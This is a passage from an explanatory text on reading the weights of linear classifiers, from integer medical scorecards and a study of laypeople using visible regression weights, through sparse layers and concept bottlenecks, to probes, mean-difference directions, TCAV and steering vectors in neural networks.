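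Other scorecards start from a trained model. The designers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, multiplied the weights of a logistic regression by 10 and rounded them. Rounding is quick but can remove features that matter in combination. Suppose a regression gives one feature a weight of 1.2 and ten others a weight of 0.4 each. Rounding to whole numbers gives weights of 1 and ten zeros, so a patient with all ten of the smaller risk factors loses 4 points, which divides the predicted odds by about 55. Multiplying by 10 first would give weights of 12 and 4, but the user would have eleven larger numbers to add. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) likewise says that turning regression weights into points loses information and makes predictions less accurate.

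Ustun and Rudin's alternative is to search directly for the best small whole numbers. Their method SLIM, which they set out in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), looks for the weights with the lowest value of

share of training examples misclassified + C × number of features used + ε × sum of the weights' sizes

where the weights must be whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10. The designer chooses C, which is the most accuracy that training will give up to remove one feature. If C is 0.01, a feature stays only if it improves accuracy by at least one percentage point. The number ε is so small that it only breaks ties, so that training returns weights of 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 2.

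Gradient descent cannot solve this problem, because whole-number weights cannot change in small steps. SLIM instead uses integer programming, in which a solver eliminates groups of candidates, much as Liu and Lodi's program does. This takes much more computation than gradient descent. Choosing five features out of 33 and giving each a non-zero whole-number weight from −10 to 10 allows about 760 billion combinations, before counting the bias.

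A later version, RiskSLIM, minimizes the log loss instead of the share of errors, so that each total corresponds to a probability. If the solver finishes, it also proves that no other scorecard within the designer's limits has a better objective value on the training data. If the scorecard is still poor, the designer knows that the limits are the cause and not the search. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) extends the approach by choosing the points to maximize the net benefit of the resulting decisions.

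### What a short scorecard costs

Ustun and Rudin tested SLIM with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, who wanted to screen patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. They had 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no features, and about 77 per cent of the patients had the disorder. The doctors required the scorecard to use at most five features and to raise a false alarm for at most 20 per cent of the patients without apnoea. The signs of its weights also had to agree with what was already known about risk factors.

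| Linear classifier | Features used | Apnoea cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM scorecard | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Squared penalty | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Support vector machine | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| Both penalties combined | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Absolute-value penalty | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |

These figures are averages over ten tests on patients left out of training. Compared with the 30-feature classifier, the scorecard missed another 4.6 per cent of the patients with apnoea, or about 68 people in a group of this size. The results varied so much from test to test that the true difference could be smaller or larger. The scorecard did much better than the other two short classifiers, although the lowest detection rate in the table is partly due to that classifier's lower rate of false alarms. Classifiers trained with an absolute-value penalty needed at least eight features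 to detect as many cases as the scorecard.

The loss from using few features can be even smaller. In *SHAPoint* (2025), logistic regressions on heart disease data reached 0.782 with three features, 0.783 with five and 0.784 with ten. Each figure is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The weights were not limited to whole numbers, so the figures do not include any loss from that restriction.

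The doctors' condition about signs also limits what a reader can learn from the scorecard. Ustun and Rudin note that the signs in many linear models conflict with experts' views because the features are correlated. Forcing the signs to match those views makes a scorecard easier to accept, but the positive sign on high blood pressure is then no evidence about the patients, because the training rules did not allow a negative one.

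### Five weights and a mistaken summary

The apnoea scorecard gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for an index of at least 40. It subtracts 6 points for being a woman. It predicts apnoea if the total is above 1.

Ustun and Rudin report that working through typical patients helped the doctors restate the scorecard as a rule. For a man, the rule predicts apnoea if he is at least 60, has high blood pressure or has a body mass index of at least 30. This matches the scorecard, since any one of these gives a man at least 2 points. For a woman, it predicts apnoea if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is at least 60 or has high blood pressure.

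The rule for women is wrong. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the scorecard predicts apnoea, but the rule does not. The correct rule is that a woman must meet at least two of three conditions: being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, and having a body mass index of at least 40.

The people who made this mistake had chosen the scorecard's conditions or written the program that trained it, and they had only five small whole numbers to consider. They understood each weight but misjudged how the weights combine, which is hard to see even from a short list. An advantage of the scorecard is that anyone can find the mistake with one addition, which would not be true of a classifier with 30 decimal weights.

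### Four experiments on apartment prices

One case cannot show how often people misread weights, or whether seeing the weights leads to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Laypeople in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. The model predicted a price rather than a class, but it used the same kind of weighted sum as a linear classifier.

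The simpler of two models used only bathrooms and floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model had the same two weights and constant, plus weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw one of the models, either with its weights or as a "black box" that displayed only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which, with one exception, the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so almost any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

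In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with their predicted and actual prices, then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. This is good evidence that seeing two weights helps people simulate a model. But people who saw eight weights were worse at guessing the predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

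Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction, but they changed it. Those who saw the two weights moved as far from the prediction as those who saw the eight-feature black box. The group that saw the weights reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

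The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. Neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. One apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models predicted about $1.5 million for it. Participants who could see the weights corrected the predicted price of the invented apartment less than those who could not. For the real apartment, the two groups' estimates differed from the prediction by similar amounts, but the estimates of those who saw the weights were further from the actual price. Participants who had no model priced the real apartment more accurately than those who had one.

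Three more experiments checked this result.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correction of large errors by people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse for the invented apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse for the invented apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warning about odd apartments for half the people | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

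The second experiment ruled out the explanation that New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there would be a model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who changed from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 had moved halfway. People with the two visible weights moved no further than people with the eight-feature black box, so again they did not rely on the model more. But this time they were no worse at correcting its large errors.

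One possible reason is that people look at an apartment more closely when they price it themselves. The researchers suspected that, in the earlier experiments, a display full of numbers had distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms. They also suspected that guessing the model's prediction had fixed a high price in participants' minds, especially if the guess was accurate.

The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a message in red stating that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the errors less than people who didn't when there was no message. Both groups corrected the errors more when the message was shown, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

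This fits the explanation that the weights distracted people but doesn't prove it. The message told participants exactly what to look for, so it could have helped them whatever the cause was. The weights may instead have made the high price seem justified. A person who sees that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 has a reason for the prediction, and may not ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in an apartment with one bedroom. In that case, participants understood the model well enough but accepted its prediction too readily.

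Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they studied only one task, and that people who price apartments for a living might behave differently. They also say the particular weights could have affected the results. In the eight-feature model, the total number of rooms had a negative weight because it correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and some participants may have thought this was a mistake.

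### When visible weights did help

Some of the evidence favours showing people the weights. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had already seen some of the model's predictions estimated the price of each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and used them. This should help on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants. The fake-review study also found a benefit when highlights showed the sign of each word's weight.

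Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a program could keep the weights hidden until the user asks, request the user's own estimate first, and give a warning when a case is unusual. They do not recommend hiding the weights from everyone, and the weights were useful in their own work. To design the test of large errors, they needed apartments that the model would price badly, and they found them by reading the weights. These made it obvious that the model would add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the apartment was. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for places where the model would fail, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another and had to notice the failure for themselves.

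## Can the weights be read when a neural network supplies the features?

Inside a neural network, the weights usually apply to features that nobody chose or named, unlike the bathrooms in the apartment study, which everyone in it understood. The network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and training adjusts all the layers together. Researchers call the numbers inside the network activations.

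A linear classifier can get its features from a neural network in two ways. In most networks that sort inputs into classes, the last layer is itself a linear classifier, and its features are the activations of the layer before it. The other way is to train a linear probe on a finished network. A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, such as stripes, from those activations. Many researchers then take the probe's weights as the direction in which the network represents the concept.

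A probe's weights still show how its score depends on the activations, but people can easily confuse what the probe uses with what the activations contain or what the network itself uses. Suppose a network has only two activations, one that is high for photographs taken on grassland and one that is high for striped surfaces, and its score for "zebra" is three times the grassland activation. A probe for stripes puts all its weight on the striped-surface activation and works perfectly. The activations contain information about stripes and the probe uses it, but the network does not, so painting out the stripes would leave the zebra score unchanged.

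This confusion does not arise with the last layer, because the classifier is part of the network. The classifier's weights show exactly how the output depends on the activations, but it is difficult to find out what those activations stand for.

### Two thousand unnamed features

The last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, uses 2,048 features to score each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection, so it has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of such networks but trained a new last layer with a penalty that combines absolute and squared weights, which sets most of the weights to zero. An accurate ImageNet layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class.

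They then tested each layer with only its most heavily weighted features (ten for ImageNet, five for the text tasks), and again with only the others.

| Task | Last layer | All features | Top features only | All but the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews | Original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
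| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

With only the five features that had the largest weights, the original film-review classifier did little better than guessing, and removing those features lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. In the sparse version, the top five features accounted for all of the accuracy.

Short lists also helped people predict what the network would do. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures illustrating five of the features a layer used for one class, along with their weights but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs fitted the features best. Their choice matched the network's 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the original; guessing would give 33 per cent. Part of the advantage comes from showing only five features, which are a large share of a list of 20 or 30 but a tiny share of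 2,048.

The most useful result came from language models that flag toxic comments. Toxic-BERT was known to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained Debiased-BERT to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave Debiased-BERT a sparse last layer and made word clouds of what activated each feature. Identity words no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43 per cent of the word clouds for features that counted against it. To check this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, and the model with the sparse layer then classified 74 per cent of them as non-toxic.

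The sparse layer is a new classifier, so its weights are only a clue to how the original one behaves. In this case the clue was good, but it took a test to show this. The same trick worked on 62 per cent of the comments with the original last layer, whose own weights had not made the problem apparent. The word clouds are also an interpretation of the features, and a feature can respond to things that its cloud leaves out.

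### Features with human names

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, remove the need to guess what the features mean. The network first estimates concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as whether a bird has black wings. A final classifier, which can be linear, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. A user who sees a wrong estimate can correct it and get a new prediction.

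If the final classifier received only true or false for each concept, its weights would be as readable as those on a scorecard. However, it usually receives a number between 0 and 1, which can hold more than one fact. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra information leakage. The paper describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, and training can lead the network to encode this information in the value for grade.

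Some invented numbers show what this does to a weight. Suppose that drug treatment is right for anyone whose tumour is high-grade or has spread, and the model recommends it when

score = 10 × "high grade" − 2

is above zero.

| True grade | Has it spread? | Value for "high grade" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| Low | Yes | 0.30 | +1.0 |
| High | No | 0.70 | +5.0 |
| High | Yes | 0.95 | +7.5 |

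The model gets all four treatments right, and it also gets all four grades right if values above 0.5 count as "high". The only weight is on grade, so a doctor would conclude that grade is the only criterion. But the spread of the cancer adds 2.5 to the score whether the grade is high or low. A doctor who knows that the tumour in the second row is low-grade might change its value from 0.30 to 0. The score would then fall to −2, and the patient would lose a treatment they need.

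*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible prediction from the true concepts. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the best prediction from the grade alone is right 75 per cent of the time, so the leakage here is 25 percentage points.

This measure misses some cases of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained models on artificial data with two concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least one concept was present. The true concepts determine the label, so no model can predict it better than one that uses them. Leakage still occurred when they trained the models to predict the concepts and the label together. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the learned values for the first concept resembled the label more than the concept. They therefore compare how much information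 the learned value and the true concept each carry about the label. In the invented example, the true grade provides 0.31 bits about the right treatment and the learned value provides 0.81.

Leaked information can be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". Someone who read the weight on "young" might wrongly infer a link between age and sex.

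One remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final classifier receives it. The final weights then apply to the network's estimates of the concepts. This reduces accuracy, since rounding would make the first two patients in the table identical.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that preventing leakage often sacrifices too much. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly unless the information gets through another way. If the list omits something important, a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions. The paper argues that leakage can be harmless if training also rewards the model for predicting well when people supply the true values of all the concepts.

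This is a good defence of using leaky models, but it gives less support for reading their weights. The weight of 10 on "high grade" would mislead a doctor even if corrections by hand usually improved the predictions. Some designers add unnamed features to capture whatever the named ones leave out. This is more open about the list's gaps, but an unnamed feature can also carry information about grade. The two features would then be correlated, and training could divide the weight between them in many ways, as with "wire" and "transfer".

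### What 148 successful probes had learned

With a probe, by contrast, the network is already trained and its activations have no names, and the researcher tries to find a named concept among them. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the term "concept activation vector" for the probe's weights, which point from examples without the concept towards examples with it.

People commonly judge a probe by its accuracy. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether that is enough. They trained one probe on ResNet-50 for each of 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every probe classified all its training pictures correctly, as a linear classifier almost always can when there are far more activations than pictures. The probes' average accuracy on new pictures was 81 per cent.

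The researchers then trained a second set of probes using only pictures without the object. For "horse", they collected 50 pictures without a horse that the first probe had wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a new probe to tell these from other pictures without horses. These probes were still right 74 per cent of the time at detecting the real object. A probe can evidently get most of its accuracy from things that tend to appear with the object.

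The weights of the two kinds of probe were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.62. Probes for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. The 0.62 probably overstates the problem, because the first probe selected the pictures that trained the second, so some similarity was inevitable. Some of the false alarms may also have been cows or donkeys, in which case the second probe learned something about the shape of a horse. Even so, a researcher who saw only the accuracy of 81 per cent could not tell whether the probe had found a direction for horses or one for paddocks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes matched their concepts better if they took account of where the object was in the picture and responded in the same way wherever it appeared.

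### Classifier weights, mean differences and patterns

A researcher who wants a direction does not have to train a classifier. The simplest alternative is to average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) credits this method for language models to Marks and Tegmark, whose work on how such models represent truth first appeared in 2023.

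Pattern-based vectors give the same direction. They come from predicting each activation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. If the labels are +1 and −1, the slope of the best prediction is half the difference between the class means, so the vector is (μ₊ − μ₋)/2. This is the pattern from the earlier section on suppressor variables, calculated without a classifier. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples from μ₊. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that this also gives half the difference when the two classes have the same number of examples.

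Classifier weights correct for noise that the activations share. For ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a squared penalty, the weights on balanced classes are proportional to

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is the formula for the best weights from the noisy two-feature example, which logistic regression also approaches when the activations are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes.

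The methods coincide when all activations are equally noisy and their noise is uncorrelated, because Σ in the formula then only rescales the difference between the means. They also coincide when λ is very large, because λ then outweighs Σ and the difference is again only rescaled. In the noisy example, the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the noise has a correlation of 0.8.

| Penalty λ | Weights proportional to | Cosine similarity with the mean difference |
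|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.997 |

A probe's weights can therefore approach the mean difference just because the researcher chose a strong penalty.

A weakness of the mean difference is that it includes everything that accompanies the concept. Suppose one activation is 1 for people with beards, another is 1 for people wearing neckties, and both are otherwise 0. If 40 per cent of people with beards wear a tie but only 10 per cent of people without beards do, the mean difference for "beard" is (1, 0.3). A probe would put no weight on the necktie activation, because the beard activation is enough to identify beards.

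In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overlap in celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties both tend to appear in pictures of men. Adding the direction for "necktie" to an image generator's activations may also give the person in the picture a moustache. The researchers added a penalty that pushes the directions for different concepts towards right angles. The directions became almost perpendicular and still separated the examples nearly as well, so quite different directions could fit the same labelled pictures.

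### Where the methods agree and where they diverge

Two papers from April 2026 compared the methods on large language models and got different results. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed models to be honest or dishonest, and compassionate or dismissive, and looked for directions that separated the resulting answers. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the logistic regression weights and the mean difference averaged 0.99 across the layers of a Llama model and 0.98 across those of a Qwen model. For honesty, it averaged 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen.

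The researchers point out that honest and dishonest answers overlapped more in the Qwen model, and suggest that the classifier's weights shifted away from the mean difference because this helped separate the overlapping cases. This is plausible given how logistic regression is trained. If all weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, every example has a predicted probability of 0.5, so the first step points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps give more influence to the examples the classifier still gets wrong.

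Yao and colleagues studied the subtler distinction between rhetorical questions and questions that ask for information. The cosine similarity between the mean difference and the trained probes was mostly below 0.7 on questions from Twitter and about 0.5 on questions from Reddit. Logistic regression and a support vector machine gave almost identical directions, but this is weak evidence that the directions are right, because both methods fit a boundary to the same labels with similar measures of error.

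On the Reddit questions, the mean difference separated the two classes almost as well as the trained probes. But the methods differed in which questions they scored as most rhetorical. Only about 40 per cent of the questions in one method's highest-scoring fifth were also in the other's. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction for rhetorical questions, and that different probes respond to different signs that a question is rhetorical.

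A direction should also stay much the same when the examples change. Said, Oguntade and colleagues tested this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), using pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They repeatedly divided 15 topics into two halves, calculated a direction from each half, and compared the two. In one English setting, the average cosine similarity between halves was 0.858 for the mean differences and 0.516 for the weights of logistic regression probes. The mean differences agreed better than the probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of summarising a message, although in six the margin was within the estimated uncertainty.

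The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where mean differences agreed best and did not repeat the test with layers chosen for the probes. Still, one would expect this result, because an average over about thirty pairs is fairly stable, whereas training a classifier also requires estimating from those pairs how thousands of activations vary together.

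A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its weights were stable. In one Yoruba setting, a probe could tell pleased from annoyed messages 62.5 per cent of the time, but the weights of probes trained on different halves of the topics were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.02.

Stability doesn't guarantee that a direction has the right meaning, either. In another Yoruba setting, the layer with the most repeatable mean difference scored 0.943 for agreement, but its direction was almost the same as the one that separated long messages from short ones. The similarity between the two was 0.997, so the layer had to be excluded.

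### Whether the network uses the direction

None of these comparisons shows that the network's own output depends on the direction. To test that, Kim and colleagues proposed a method called TCAV. For each image of a class, say zebras, it calculates how fast the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved a little in the direction v:

sensitivity = g · v

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the zebra score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the sensitivity is positive. People read a score near 1 as a sign that the concept supports the class and a score near 0 as a sign that it counts against it.

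The result can depend on the method that produced v. In the noisy example, the concept affects only the first activation. Suppose the later layers use only the second, so that g = (0, 1) and the concept has no effect on the output. With the probe's weights, the sensitivity is −0.8 for every image and the TCAV score is 0, which suggests that the concept counts strongly against the class. The mean difference correctly gives zero sensitivity, but only with unlimited data. In a real sample, the second entry of v might be 0.01, which would make the TCAV score 1, or −0.01, which would make it 0.

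More random examples do not solve this. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proved that the variance of these vectors falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples contrasted with the concept. With ten times as many, the 0.01 would typically shrink to about 0.003, but its sign would be just as unpredictable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity close to zero adds about one half.

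A larger N also doesn't remove the effect of the choice of contrast. Suppose striped images have average activations of (3, 2). Subtracting the average for everyday photographs, (1, 2), gives a mean difference of (2, 0), while subtracting the average for plain drawings, (3, 0), gives (0, 2). Both are directions for "stripes", but they are at right angles. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the choice of contrast rather arbitrary and warn that the vectors can depend on it strongly.

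A more direct test is to change the activations and see how the network's output changes. Herbster and colleagues instructed the Llama model to be dishonest about its mistakes, and another model rated its answers 24 out of 100 for honesty on average. When they added a multiple of the honesty direction to the activations at one layer, the average rose to 75, compared with 93 for a model instructed to be honest. This shows that the later layers respond to movement in that direction, which probe accuracy could not have shown.

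Even this does not identify one direction as the one the network uses. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calculated mean differences for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions were distinct, yet they changed the model's behaviour about equally well. The sensitivity formula shows how that can happen. If g = (1, 1), moving one unit along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the output by 1, although the two directions are perpendicular.
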